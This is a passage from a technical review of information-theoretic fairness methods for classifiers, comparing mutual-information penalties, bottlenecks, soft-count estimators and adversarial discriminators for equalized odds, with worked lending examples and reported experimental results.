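Here Q(U) can be any fixed distribution, usually a standard normal one, and Q(Y|U) any classifier. Both bounds hold because divergences are never negative.

Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, considered an organisation that releases data without knowing what others will predict from it. Their main method maximises I(X;U|Z) under a limit on I(U;Z), so it concerns demographic parity. When labels are available, they extend it to equalized odds with a bound that amounts to

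I(U;Z|Y) ≤ average of D(P(Z|U,Y) ‖ w(Z)),

where w is a fixed set of group shares. If w holds the shares in the whole population, the right-hand side exceeds the CMI by exactly I(Y;Z), the legacy term. Even a perfectly fair representation would then appear to violate a limit set below the legacy term. Using separate shares for each label removes the excess.

A second difficulty is that P(Z|U,Y) is unknown, so a discriminator has to estimate it. An inaccurate discriminator makes the computed value too low, so the bound is guaranteed only if the discriminator is perfect. Song and colleagues also use a bound on all the information in U. This bound always holds and needs no discriminator, but limiting it tightly also removes useful information.

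They also let the user set limits directly. During training, the penalty weight for each limit rises while the representation exceeds that limit and falls when it is below the limit. On the Adult income data, they set a limit of 0.1 nats for each of demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity, and a single training run met all three. Finding suitable fixed weights by repeated doubling took 12 times as much computation.

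However, a limit of 0.1 nats guarantees little. About 24 per cent of people in the Adult data have high incomes, so even if the groups were the same size, the bound derived earlier from Pinsker's inequality would allow true positive rates to differ by 0.91. The measured violation of equalized odds was much smaller, at 0.123. For LAFTR, an adversarial method, the violation was 0.074 when it was trained for equalized odds and 0.244 when it was trained for demographic parity.

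### When the objective targets the wrong dependence

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues proposed the conditional fairness bottleneck, which later researchers have used as a starting point. It minimises

I(U;Z) + I(X;U|Z,Y) subject to I(U;Y|Z) ≥ r.

The representation must keep a certain amount of information about the label beyond what the group reveals, and discard everything else. Using the chain rule again, they rewrite the weighted problem as minimising

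I(X;U) − β I(U;Y|Z).

This is easy to implement by giving the protected attribute Z as an extra input to the label predictor in an ordinary neural bottleneck. Since the predictor already has Z, also encoding Z in U doesn't improve the prediction, and compression tends to remove it.

But the paper warns that the method does not necessarily reduce violations of equalized odds. It penalises I(U;Z), which can be smaller than I(U;Z|Y), so lowering the first need not lower the second. The employer who hires the qualified half of one group and the unqualified half of the other is an extreme case. Compare this employer with one who hires exactly the qualified people in both groups, and let U be the hiring decision. For both employers, I(U;Z) is zero, and I(X;U) and I(U;Y|Z) are 0.693 nats. The objective therefore has the same value for both, although the CMI is 0.693 nats for the first employer and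 zero for the second. Training does not penalise the first employer for hiring the unqualified half of one group, because the predictor receives Z and can reverse the decisions for that group.

In the experiments on Adult, raising β increased accuracy and the demographic-parity gap but had no clear effect on equalized odds. On COMPAS, the larger of the two error-rate gaps did depend on β. It was 0.00 at β = 7.76 and 0.13 at β = 34.8 for a logistic regression trained on the representation. The paper suggests replacing I(U;Z) with I(U;Z|Y) in the quantity to minimise. This distinguishes the two employers, but it still gives a nat of group information the same weight as a nat of irrelevant detail. In the lending example, the quantity is lower for the representation that records the group (0.325 nats) than for the one that records payment history (0.500 nats).

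### A tunable bottleneck

Gronowski, Paul and colleagues (2022), in *Classification Utility, Fairness, and Compactness via Tunable Information Bottleneck and Rényi Measures*, start from this corrected sum and add a reward for accuracy:

I(U;Z|Y) + I(X;U|Z,Y) − λ1 I(U;Y) − λ2 I(U;Y|Z).

The first two terms add up to I(X;U) − I(U;Y), so the objective becomes

I(X;U) − β1 I(U;Y) − β2 I(U;Y|Z),

with β1 = λ1 + 1 and β2 = λ2. The fairness term has disappeared from the formula, and nobody has to estimate it. Setting β2 to zero gives the ordinary bottleneck, and setting β1 to zero gives the conditional fairness bottleneck.

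Raising β1 relative to β2 should work against equalized odds, because the weight on I(U;Z|Y) is fixed at 1 and a higher β1 only increases the reward for accuracy. Gronowski and colleagues suggest the opposite. In the lending example, the objective favours the payment record over the group only if β2 is more than about 2.4 times β1.

The Rényi measures enter through the compression term. For two distributions P and Q, the Rényi divergence of order ρ is

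D_ρ(P‖Q) = ln [Σ P(v)^ρ Q(v)^(1−ρ)] / (ρ − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order ρ approaches the Kullback-Leibler divergence as ρ approaches 1. It never decreases as ρ rises, so using it in place of D(P(U|x) ‖ Q(U)) still gives an upper bound on I(X;U) when ρ is above 1. In most of the image experiments, however, Gronowski and colleagues used values below 1, for which the bound can fail. At those values, ρ only adjusts the strength of compression, with no compression at ρ = 0.

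They tested the method on three image collections, each time leaving one subgroup out of the training data. EyePACS contains photographs of retinas, and the task was to detect diabetic eye disease fairly across skin tones. The training set had 10,346 images of diseased eyes from light-skinned people and none from dark-skinned people. The other tasks were to predict age in CelebA, with skin tone as the protected attribute, and gender in FairFace, with race as the protected attribute. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the larger of the two error-rate gaps in percentage points. For the Rényi method, the table gives results for the setting with the smallest gap.

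| | EyePACS | CelebA | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without a fairness method | 73.4 / 36.3 | 70.6 / 60.4 | 74.0 / 44.0 |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 74.1 / 20.7 | 71.8 / 51.5 | 73.9 / 44.9 |
| Conditional fairness bottleneck | 77.8 / 12.5 | 71.8 / 51.6 | 75.6 / 40.3 |
| Rényi bottleneck | 79.7 / 11.5 | 76.9 / 7.8 | 82.1 / 26.4 |

Accuracy and fairness improved together, probably because the test sets were balanced and the original network did badly on the missing subgroup. The comparison also favours the new method, because two extra settings were tuned for it while the weight of each competing method was fixed at 30.

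The EyePACS result did not carry over well when the protected attribute was ethnicity. On 400 images with clinician-recorded ethnicity, the same Rényi network had a gap of 16.0 points, no better than the original network, while the ordinary bottleneck had a gap of 4.0. But with only 100 images for each combination of diagnosis and ethnicity, each gap has a standard error of about 6 points. On COMPAS, accuracy was 68.2 per cent at the most accurate setting and only 57.6 per cent at the setting closest to equalized odds.

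### Designing a representation from the features alone

Zamani and colleagues avoid neural networks and look for formulas. Their designer knows the joint probabilities of X, Y and Z but observes only X for each person. The aim is to maximise I(U;Y) under three conditions: I(U;Z|Y) = 0, I(X;U) ≤ r, and a limit on leakage for every output u,

Σ_z [P(z|u) − P(z)]² / P(z) ≤ ε².

The leakage limit keeps the mix of groups among people who receive the same output close to the mix in the population. It allows slight unconditional dependence between U and Z, but their conditional dependence must be zero.

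They assume that the features are related to the group only through the label, and that the tables of P(z|y) and P(y|x) are invertible matrices. X, Y and Z must then all have the same number of values. Under these assumptions, a small change in the mix of groups determines the change in everything else. Write P(z|u) = P(z) + ε J_u(z), and let M be the matrix of P(z|y). Inverting M gives

P(y|u) = P(y) + ε (M⁻¹J_u)(y).

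For two nearly equal distributions, the divergence is about half the sum of squared differences, each divided by the original probability. So

I(U;Y) ≈ (ε²/2) Σ_u P(u) Σ_y [(M⁻¹J_u)(y)]² / P(y).

A second inversion gives a similar expression for I(X;U). The design is now a quadratic program in which we choose the shifts J_u to maximise one quadratic expression while keeping others within limits.

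After rescaling, the problem is to find the direction that a certain matrix stretches most. The stretching factor, σ, is a singular value of that matrix. The solution has two equally likely outputs, which shift the mix of groups by the same amount in opposite directions, and its utility is ε²σ²/2. If this solution would exceed the compression limit, the designer reduces the shift. This method solves the approximate problem exactly when there are two groups and gives a lower bound on the best utility when there are more.

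In the worked example, all three variables are binary. The probability of Y = 1 is 0.25 for the quarter of people with X = 1 and 0.40 for everyone else. The probability of Z = 1 is 0.5 when Y = 1 and 0.2 otherwise. The compression limit is 0.2 nats, and the singular value is 3.20, so utility is about 5.1ε². At ε = 0.01, the encoder gives the first output to 71 per cent of people with X = 1 and 43 per cent of the others. Among people given the first output, 30.4 per cent have Z = 1 and 34.7 per cent have Y = 1, compared with 31.3 and 37.8 per cent among those given the second. The encoder's output, U, contains only 0.0005 nats of information about the label Y.

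Zamani and colleagues compare the formula with an exhaustive search for ε between 0.005 and 0.05 and find close agreement when ε is small. Their theorem requires ε to be below about 0.0125 in this example. At 0.05, the formula gives a utility of 0.0128 nats, which is impossible because X contains only 0.0095 nats of information about Y.

A more basic limitation is that the equalized-odds condition excludes nothing here, because the derivation assumes that X is independent of Z given Y. Without the compression limit, the designer could pass on X unchanged, satisfying equalized odds exactly with about 18 times the utility of the design at ε = 0.01. The restriction on the design comes from the leakage limit, which concerns demographic parity. This condition comes from a related line of work, in which *On Information Theoretic Fairness* (Zamani, Rodríguez-Gálvez and Skoglund, 2024) requires I(U;Z)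 = 0, *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) allows a small positive value, and *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) applies a limit to each output separately. Equalized odds does exclude some representations if an address reveals the group even among people who all repaid, but the derivation no longer applies in that case because X and Z are dependent given Y.

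## Computing the penalty from counts during training

Methods that learn a fair representation have to bound CMI or train a discriminator to estimate it, because a neural representation can take a continuum of values. CMI is much simpler to calculate if the penalty applies to the model's predicted probabilities and Y and Z each take only a few values. Xu uses a plug-in estimator, which puts observed frequencies into the formula for CMI, and recomputes the estimate at every training step.

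### From a batch of predictions to a penalty

A neural network learns from one small batch of examples at a time and adjusts its parameters slightly after each. For each batch, Xu's estimator does the following:

1. It divides the people by label.
2. Within each label, it averages the predicted probabilities for each group and for everyone together.
3. It computes the divergence of each group's average from the overall average.
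4. It adds up the divergences, weighting each by the share of the batch that has that label and belongs to that group.

For a yes-or-no prediction, let r_yz be the average predicted probability among people with label y in group z, and r_y the average among everyone with label y. If n_yz of the B people in the batch have label y and belong to group z, the estimate is

Î = Σ_y Σ_z (n_yz / B) D(r_yz ‖ r_y),

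where D compares two yes-or-no distributions with these probabilities of "yes". With more than two classes, each average becomes a list with one entry per class, and the rest stays the same.

These are soft counts, so an applicant with a predicted probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of an approval and 0.3 of a refusal. A hard count would record one approval. The predictor output U is therefore a decision that the bank draws at random, approving the applicant with the predicted probability.

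Take an invented batch of ten applicants:

| | Predicted probabilities | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, group a | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Repaid, group b | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Defaulted, group a | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Defaulted, group b | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2 |

The average among all six repayers is 0.7, and among all four defaulters it is 0.3. The divergences for repayers are

- group a: 0.8 ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) = 0.0257 nats
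- group b: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.0872 nats

Four of the six repayers belong to group a, so the weighted average is 0.0462 nats. For defaulters, the divergences are 0.0226 and 0.0257, which average 0.0242. Repayers make up 60% of the batch, so the penalty is 0.6 × 0.0462 + 0.4 × 0.0242 = 0.037 nats.

### Why training needs probabilities rather than decisions

Training adjusts a network's parameters by following gradients, which give how fast the objective changes as each parameter changes. A penalty computed from hard decisions has no useful gradient. If the bank approves everyone who scores above 0.5, raising the score of the repayer at 0.3 to 0.4 leaves the penalty unchanged. Raising it past 0.5 lifts group b's approval rate among repayers from 50 to 100 per cent, and the penalty jumps. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the cut-off.

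An average of probabilities changes smoothly with each of them. Differentiating the formula above for a yes-or-no prediction shows that a small increase in one person's predicted probability changes the penalty at the rate

(1/B) × [ ln( r_yz / (1 − r_yz) ) − ln( r_y / (1 − r_y) ) ].

The bracket is the log-odds of the group's average minus the log-odds of the overall average. For the two repayers in group b it is 0 − 0.847, so raising either one's probability by 0.01 lowers the penalty by about 0.0008 nats. For repayers in group a it is 0.539, so lowering their probabilities lowers the penalty. The penalty changes at the same rate with the score of anyone who has the same label and group, whatever that score is, because it depends on scores only through the averages.

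Hard decisions can be optimised without gradients, but this takes much longer. In *A differentiable and uncertainty-aware mutual information regularizer for bias mitigation*, Incremona, Pozzi and colleagues compared a penalty on predicted probabilities with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of models and repeatedly selects, combines and randomly alters them. On 50,000 simulated records, training with gradients took 47 minutes and the genetic algorithm took almost 15 hours. On 500,000 records, they took about 12 hours and 18 days.

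### Balancing the two losses

Adding the penalty to the prediction loss requires a weight, and a suitable one is hard to guess because the two quantities can have gradients of very different sizes. Xu divides each by the size of its own gradient and minimises

(1 − m) × (prediction loss / g_pred) + m × (Î / g_CMI).

Here m is a mixing weight between 0 and 1. The two divisors measure how strongly the prediction loss and the penalty respond to changes in the network's last internal layer, averaged over the batch. The algorithm recomputes the divisors for every batch but treats them as constants when it updates the network. It also adds a tiny number to each to avoid dividing by zero.

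This is equivalent to an ordinary penalty whose weight changes from batch to batch:

λ = [m / (1 − m)] × (g_pred / g_CMI).

For example, if m = 0.5 and the gradient sizes are 0.2 and 0.01, λ is 20. If the CMI gradient then halves, λ doubles to 40.

Normalising matters most when the model is nearly fair. For small gaps between groups, CMI is proportional to the square of the gap, so its gradient is proportional to the gap. Under a fixed λ, the penalty's effect on training therefore weakens as the gap closes. Dividing by the gradient's size keeps the effect constant, much as if the bank penalised the gap instead of its square.

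This approach has two drawbacks. The bank no longer sets λ, the penalty per nat of CMI, directly, but chooses m and learns the resulting λ only as training proceeds. The penalty is also as strong in a batch where the groups differ only by chance as in one where the model is unfair, so small batches can push the model in random directions.

Xu tested the normalisation on the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, predicting which of the 20 most common occupations a person has, with nine racial groups as the protected attribute. Without normalisation, the models stayed in a narrow range with little CMI but also little information about occupation. With it, varying m produced a much wider and smoother range of trade-offs, and the models ranked occupations more accurately at low CMI. Xu concludes that the raw penalty is badly scaled relative to the prediction loss. However, the raw version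 leaves both the penalty and the prediction loss unnormalised, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalising the penalty. The raw version also multiplies the penalty by a single fixed factor, and a more careful search for that factor might have narrowed the difference.

### Chance differences in small batches

Even if a model is perfectly fair, approval rates in a batch will differ slightly between groups by chance. CMI cannot be negative, so these differences never cancel out across batches, and the plug-in estimate is too high on average.

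For hard counts we can work out by how much. Let K_U, K_Y and K_Z be the number of possible decisions, labels and groups. Among n people with the same label, if decisions are independent of group, then 2n times the estimated mutual information approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (K_U − 1)(K_Z − 1) degrees of freedom. The mean of that distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so the estimate averages (K_U − 1)(K_Z − 1)/(2n) when the true value is zero. Weighting by the label's share of the batch, n/B, cancels n, so every label contributes the same amount. The total is

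bias ≈ K_Y (K_U − 1)(K_Z − 1) / (2B).

Xu derives the same formula for models that are not fair, provided that every combination of decision, label and group has a positive probability.

For a yes-or-no task with two groups and a batch of 256, the bias is 2/512, or about 0.004 nats. This is about a tenth of the 0.037 nats in the example, but more than six times 0.0006 nats, the threshold that guarantees error-rate gaps of at most 0.05 when both labels and both groups are equally common.

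With 20 occupations and nine groups, the formula gives a bias of 20 × 19 × 8 / 1,024, or about 3 nats, for a batch of 512. This is impossible, because CMI cannot exceed the entropy of the group, which is at most ln 9, or 2.2 nats. The formula is accurate only when each combination occurs many times, but a batch of 512 has, on average, fewer than three people for each of the 180 combinations of label and group. A batch would need about 152,000 people for the formula to give a bias of 0.01 nats.

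The estimate also varies around its mean. Xu proves that for large enough batches, with probability at least 1 − δ, it lies within

C √( ln(2/δ) / B )

of that mean, so a batch four times as large halves the margin. The constant C depends on the number of possible values and on how rare the rarest label and combination are. Without a numerical value for C, the theorem gives the rate of improvement but not the likely error in a particular batch. For a fair yes-or-no model with two groups, the chi-squared approximation is more informative. At B = 256, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.004 nats, as large as its mean.

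An auditor can subtract the approximate bias from a reported value, but this does not help training because subtracting a constant leaves the gradient unchanged. Xu considers it an advantage that hard counts tend to overestimate dependence, since a poorly trained discriminator tends to underestimate it.

### Why soft counts vary less

Drawing a decision from a predicted probability adds the randomness of a coin toss to whatever differences there are between people's scores. Soft counts average the probabilities directly and so avoid the coin toss. Among people with the same label, let v be the variance of the scores and r their mean. If the scores have the same distribution in every group, the same approximation as before gives

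soft bias ≈ hard bias × v / (r(1 − r)).

The ratio equals 1 only when every score is 0 or 1. If repayers' scores have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the ratio is 0.0225/0.21, or about 0.11. If the ratio is similar among defaulters, the bias at B = 256 falls from 0.004 to about 0.0004 nats.

Hard counts can also be unstable in small batches. For the ten applicants, a cut-off of 0.5 gives a CMI of 0.218 nats, almost six times the soft value of 0.037. Each group has so few members with each label that one person crossing the cut-off can change an approval rate by half.

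Xu's theorem covers only hard counts. Xu expects soft counts to become accurate at a similar rate as batches grow, but treats the bias formula only as a reference point for them. In an extreme case from the experiments, a baseline gives everyone a probability of 0.05 for each of the 20 occupations. Its soft CMI is zero in every sample, however small, whereas hard counts of occupations drawn at random with those probabilities would give a large positive estimate.

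Xu tested whether batch size matters by training models on the occupation data with batches of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096. All four sizes produced similar curves of utility against CMI, and larger batches made them slightly smoother. The test covers a narrower range than these numbers suggest, because the main data set has only 2,576 people and five-fold cross-validation leaves about 2,060 of them for training. A batch of 2,048 is therefore nearly the whole training set, and a batch of 4,096 is larger than it. The occupation models were also weak. The best penalised model with a CMI of at most 0.005 nats was right 8.7 per cent of the time when its predictions were drawn at random, compared with 5 per cent for the baseline. Probabilities that vary so little from person to person produce little sampling noise, so a more confident model might be more sensitive to batch size.

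Soft counts do not help when a group is missing from the batch. Suppose a group makes up 1 per cent of applicants and half of its members repay. About 28 per cent of batches of 256 will contain no repayers from that group, and in those batches the penalty does not constrain how the model treats the group's repayers. Most of the other batches will contain only one or two.

### Using the whole training set as one batch

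Monnier and colleagues also estimate mutual information from sums of predicted probabilities. Among people who share a label, their formula is algebraically the same as Xu's. Unlike Xu, they add the penalty to the loss with a fixed weight and do not normalise the gradients. They chose counts over discriminators and variational bounds to save computation and avoid underestimating the dependence.

The experiments on the Adult income data put all 33,916 training records in one batch so that every group was represented. The small network had one hidden layer of 16 units and made up to 500 passes through the data. This is practical for a table of census records, but large image models need smaller batches. In the experiments on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, each pass used 8,000 images. The groups combined sex with whether a person was labelled "chubby". Women without that label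 outnumbered women with it by hundreds to one, so typically only a couple of dozen of the 8,000 images would show a woman with the label.

They did not train a model for equalized odds. On the Adult data they tested three other criteria:

- demographic parity, using everyone's predictions
- equal opportunity, using only people with high incomes
- equal accuracy, using the probability that the model gives to each person's true label

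In each case, raising the penalty weight reduced the corresponding mutual information and generally narrowed the gaps between groups. The shortage of people with high incomes that made equal opportunity hard to achieve would also affect equalized odds.

When Monnier and colleagues penalised differences in accuracy between groups, those differences nearly vanished, but the gaps in the rate of positive predictions barely shrank and the gaps in true positive rates grew substantially. This can happen because a model can be equally accurate in two groups while making most of its mistakes on low earners in one group and on high earners in the other.

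The CelebA experiments tested only demographic parity. One task was to predict whether a person has blond, brown or black hair, which the formula handles without modification. The strongest penalty reduced the mutual information between the predicted colour and the group by 96 per cent and accuracy by 9.1 per cent.

### Smoothing and dropout

Incremona and colleagues also replace decisions with probabilities, but they penalize I(U;Z), so their method targets demographic parity. They state that it does not guarantee equalized odds or equal opportunity. Applying the penalty separately within each label would target CMI, but they did not test this.

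They write a group's average prediction as a sum over every possible profile of features:

P(u|z) = Σ_x P(u|x) P(x|z).

With ten features, some of which take 100 values, most profiles occur once or never, so the frequencies P(x|z) are unreliable. To address this, kernel smoothing also counts each person towards similar profiles, giving less weight to profiles that differ in more features. The method computes the smoothed frequencies once, from the whole training set, and only the predictions change from batch to batch.

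The sparse table is a limited problem because putting the raw frequencies into the sum gives the average predicted probability of the people in the group, which is the quantity Xu uses. That average can be reliable even when every profile is unique. Smoothing in effect adds the model's predictions for people with slightly different profiles. This may still help. In the experiments, moderate smoothing left less dependence between decisions and groups than very little smoothing did, but too much made the results slightly worse.

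The other addition, Monte Carlo dropout, guards against overconfident predictions. Dropout switches off a random part of the network, here a fifth of its parameters. The method does this ten times for each batch, computes the penalty each time and averages the results. Mutual information is convex in the predictions when the group shares are fixed, so this average is never smaller than the soft mutual information of the averaged predictions. The penalty may therefore overstate how much decisions depend on the group, but it never understates it. This holds only for decisions drawn at random from the averaged probabilities.

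Incremona and colleagues give the penalty a weight between 0 and 1 and the prediction loss the remainder, and they measure mutual information using hard decisions. On simulated data with two protected attributes, a weight of 0.7 reduced the mutual information from 0.0229 to 0.0113 and accuracy from 79.2 to 78.7 per cent. Accuracy fell more on data from the 2001 Dutch census. The task there was to predict whether a person has a high-level occupation, and the protected attributes were sex and age group. A weight of 0.2 reduced the mutual information from 0.0126 to 0.0097 and accuracy from 79.6 to 77.6 per cent. A weight of 0.8 reduced them to 0.0080 and 74.9 per cent.

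### Equal averages, unequal decisions

The main limitation of soft counts is that they treat decisions as random draws, whereas a bank usually approves applicants whose scores exceed a cut-off. Suppose every repayer in group a has a score of 0.6, while half of the repayers in group b have 0.3 and the other half 0.9. Both groups average 0.6, so repayers contribute nothing to the penalty. The penalty's gradient is also zero for each repayer's score, so it does not push training to change those scores.

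With a cut-off of 0.5, the bank approves all repayers in group a and half of those in group b. If the groups are the same size, the mutual information between decision and group among repayers is 0.216 nats.

If the soft penalty is zero, decisions that the bank draws at random with the predicted probabilities satisfy equalized odds. Among people with the same label, any amount proportional to the score also has the same average in both groups. For example, if repayers in both groups have an average score of 0.6 and the bank lends each applicant £10,000 times their score, they receive £6,000 on average in each group. Other features of the score's distribution can still differ between the groups, such as its spread or the share of people above a particular cut-off.

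Soft mutual information can be higher or lower than the mutual information of the hard decisions. Suppose everyone in group a scores 0.6 and everyone in group b scores 0.9. With a cut-off of 0.5, everyone is approved, so the hard decisions have zero mutual information with the group, while the soft value is 0.063 nats if the groups are equally large. Incremona and colleagues argue from the data-processing inequality that the soft value is always a lower bound, because the random decision is a noisy version of the hard one. Their argument fails because the random decision depends on the score, which contains more information than the hard decision.

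They also give a limit, valid for a cut-off of 0.5, on how far the soft value can fall below the mutual information of the yes-or-no decisions. The limit is the entropy of the least certain prediction. It is rarely useful, because a single person with a score of 0.5 raises it to ln 2, and the mutual information of a yes-or-no decision can never exceed ln 2.

The shortfall was moderate in their simulated data. They divided the test set into six bins by prediction uncertainty. The soft value was generally within 2 per cent of the hard value where the model was most confident, and 20 to 25 per cent below it where the model was least confident.

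### Lowering the penalty by making scores less confident

A model can reduce the soft penalty without changing any decisions by moving all its scores closer together. If we move every score in the batch of ten halfway towards 0.5, the penalty falls from 0.037 to 0.008 nats. Everyone remains on the same side of a 0.5 cut-off, so the hard decisions still have a CMI of 0.218 nats. The prediction loss discourages this, since log-loss rises when a model is less confident than it should be, but a large enough penalty weight can outweigh this effect. Moving the scores together also reduces the bias that sampling noise adds to soft counts, which lowers the penalty further.

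Something similar seems to have happened in the simulations by Incremona and colleagues. When they raised the penalty weight from 0.2 to 0.6, the accuracy of the hard decisions and their mutual information with the protected attributes stayed the same to four decimal places, but the probabilities changed. The researchers altered each simulated person's protected attributes, along with the features that depend on them, and measured how much the prediction moved. As the weight rose, the average change in probability fell by 31 per cent, from 0.335 to 0.232, but the share of decisions that flipped fell only from 0.509 to 0.495.

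Xu's results support the same conclusion. Xu reports the equalized-odds gap, which averages the largest differences between groups in false positive and false negative rates. Xu also reports the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The AUROC does not depend on the cut-off, and a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For each limit on the gap, Xu lists the setting with the highest AUROC within that limit.

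On the COMPAS data, a mixing weight of 0.7 gave an AUROC of 0.697 and a gap of 0.007 for randomly drawn decisions. For decisions made with a cut-off, the best model with a gap of at most 0.05 used a mixing weight of 1, which ignores the prediction loss, and had an AUROC of 0.525. The model with a weight of 0.7 would have been the best if it had met this limit, so its gap must have been more than 0.05 with a cut-off, even though Xu chose each cut-off partly to keep the gap small.

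The same reasoning applies to CelebA, where the task was to predict whether a person is smiling. With a mixing weight of 0.9, the gap was 0.004 when decisions were drawn at random and more than 0.02 when they were made with a cut-off. The model ranked photographs well, with an AUROC of 0.894, but its randomly drawn decisions were right only 54 per cent of the time. Most of its probabilities must have been too close together for a random draw to distinguish smiling faces from others. A cut-off inside that narrow range turns small differences in probability into different decisions.

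A cut-off can hide or create dependence, so a bank that uses one should measure CMI on both its decisions and its predicted probabilities.

### Training for a known cut-off

If the bank knows its cut-off in advance, it can bring the penalty closer to the decisions by passing each score s through a steep but smooth curve before averaging, such as

1 / (1 + exp(−(s − 0.5)/0.05)).

This turns scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 into about 0.02, 0.88 and 1.00. In the example where both groups of repayers average 0.6, the transformed averages are 0.88 and 0.51. The mutual information among repayers rises from zero to 0.086 nats, so training can now lower the penalty by reducing the disparity.

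A steeper curve approximates the decisions better but brings back the problems of hard counts. The gradient becomes very small for scores far from the cut-off, and the transformed scores approach 0 and 1, where sampling noise is greatest. The penalty also promotes fairness only at the cut-off for which the bank designed the curve.

Controlling the whole distribution of scores requires a larger batch to keep the bias low. The bank could divide the scores into ten bands and penalise the CMI of the band, using smooth boundaries so that the penalty still has a gradient. K_U would rise from 2 to 10, which multiplies the bias for hard counts by nine. With two labels, two groups and a batch of 256, that bias would be about 0.035 nats, and the bank would need a batch of about 2,300 to bring it back to 0.004.

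## Training against an opponent that tries to recover the protected attribute

The bank can estimate the CMI by counting when the predictor's output takes only a few values. A full score or a learned representation can take so many values that most occur only once, so the bank needs another method. It can train a second model, the discriminator, to guess the group Z from the output U and the label Y. If the best possible discriminator does no better than it would with Y alone, the CMI is zero.

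### CMI as an improvement in guessing

Let q(z|u,y) be the probability that the discriminator gives to group z after seeing the output and the label. Its cross-entropy is its average log-loss:

CE(q) = −Σ P(u,y,z) ln q(z|u,y).

Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FR-Train*, prove that

I(U;Z|Y) = H(Z|Y) − min CE(q),

where the minimum is over all possible discriminators. They use Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter proof. Comparing the guesses q with the true probabilities P(z|u,y) gives

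CE(q) = H(Z|U,Y) + Σ P(u,y) D( P(Z|u,y) ‖ q(Z|u,y) ).

The divergences are never negative, and they are all zero when the guesses equal the true probabilities. The lowest cross-entropy is therefore H(Z|U,Y), and subtracting it from H(Z|Y) gives the CMI by definition.

For the second bank, whose groups and labels are all equally common, the label says nothing about the group, so H(Z|Y) is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The best discriminator also uses the decision:

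| | People | Best guess: probability of group a |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, approved | 350 | 0.571 |
| Repaid, refused | 150 | 0.333 |
| Defaulted, approved | 75 | 0.667 |
| Defaulted, refused | 425 | 0.471 |

These guesses have a cross-entropy of 0.676 nats, which gives the CMI of 0.017. If the discriminator picked one group for each person, it would be right 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent without access to the decision.

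The discriminator needs the label as an input. Without the label, the lowest cross-entropy the discriminator can reach is H(Z|U), and the method measures I(U;Z), the violation of demographic parity. For this bank, I(U;Z) is 0.012 nats.

### The training loop

The bank wants a predictor that keeps even the best discriminator's cross-entropy high. Training alternates between the two models:

1. Train the predictor alone until it is reasonably accurate.
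2. Hold the predictor fixed and update the discriminator several times to lower its cross-entropy.
3. Hold the discriminator fixed and update the predictor once to lower (prediction loss − λ × cross-entropy).
4. Return to step 2.

H(Z|Y) does not depend on the predictor, so subtracting λ times the cross-entropy has the same effect as adding λ times the estimated CMI. If the discriminator is at its optimum, small changes to its guesses have no first-order effect on its loss, so holding it fixed in step 3 gives the same gradient as the CMI itself. This is why the discriminator gets more updates than the predictor. Roh and colleagues use three or five per predictor update.

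They tested the loop for equalized odds on synthetic data, COMPAS and the Adult income data, with sex as the protected attribute in the two real data sets. Their system also has another discriminator that guards against tampered training data. The table compares their method with ordinary logistic regression. The fairness figures appear to be ratios of the lower to the higher rate of positive predictions, so 1 means equality.

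| | Ratio among Y = 0 | Ratio among Y = 1 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.351 → 0.888 | 0.804 → 0.936 | 88.5 → 86.5 |
| COMPAS | 0.427 → 0.718 | 0.557 → 0.959 | 67.4 → 62.8 |
| Adult | 0.286 → 0.503 | 0.909 → 0.917 | 84.8 → 84.2 |

Every ratio moved closer to equality, but none reached it. On Adult, one sex's false positive rate was still only about half the other's. The only baseline for equalized odds is a model with no fairness penalty, so these results do not show whether a simpler penalty would have done as well.

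### What a weak discriminator misses

If the discriminator is not optimal, the formula for CE(q) implies that the estimate H(Z|Y) − CE(q) is below the CMI by exactly the average divergence between the true probabilities and the discriminator's guesses. For example, if training leaves the second bank's discriminator at a cross-entropy of 0.690, the estimate is 0.003 nats instead of 0.017.

If the CMI estimate is too low, the guarantee based on it can be false. When both groups and both labels are equally common, Pinsker's inequality limits each error-rate gap to 0.26 for a CMI of 0.017 nats. An estimate of 0.003 nats would lower that limit to 0.11, which is wrong because the bank's true positive rates differ by 0.20.

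A discriminator can underestimate the dependence because it has had too few updates or because its form is too simple. Roh and colleagues use a single-layer network, which for two groups amounts to logistic regression on the score. In the earlier example, every repayer in group a scores 0.6, while half of those in group b score 0.3 and half 0.9. The two groups have the same average, so the best logistic regression has a slope of zero and the estimated dependence is zero. A discriminator that could learn any function of the score would identify every repayer's group, giving an estimate of 0.693 nats. The method therefore detects this disparity, which soft counts miss, only if the discriminator is flexible enough.

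The discriminator's estimate is a variational lower bound, a quantity that never exceeds the true value and reaches it when we maximise over a rich enough family of functions. Another bound of this kind, due to Donsker and Varadhan, is

I(U;Z|Y=y) ≥ E[T(U,Z)] − ln E′[exp T(U,Z)],

where T is any function. E averages over the real pairs of output and group among people with label y, and E′ over pairs matched at random within that label. MINE, a well-known neural estimator of mutual information, trains a network to play the part of T.

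Kang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *INFOFAIR*, object to minimizing such lower bounds to reduce dependence. Lowering the bound need not lower the dependence itself, so the approach requires a well-trained estimator at every stage of training. If the two models start from a poor point, they may never reach a good solution. This objection is sound for training, but the bound is more useful for an audit. A high estimate on new data is evidence of real dependence, though a low one may only mean that the discriminator is weak.

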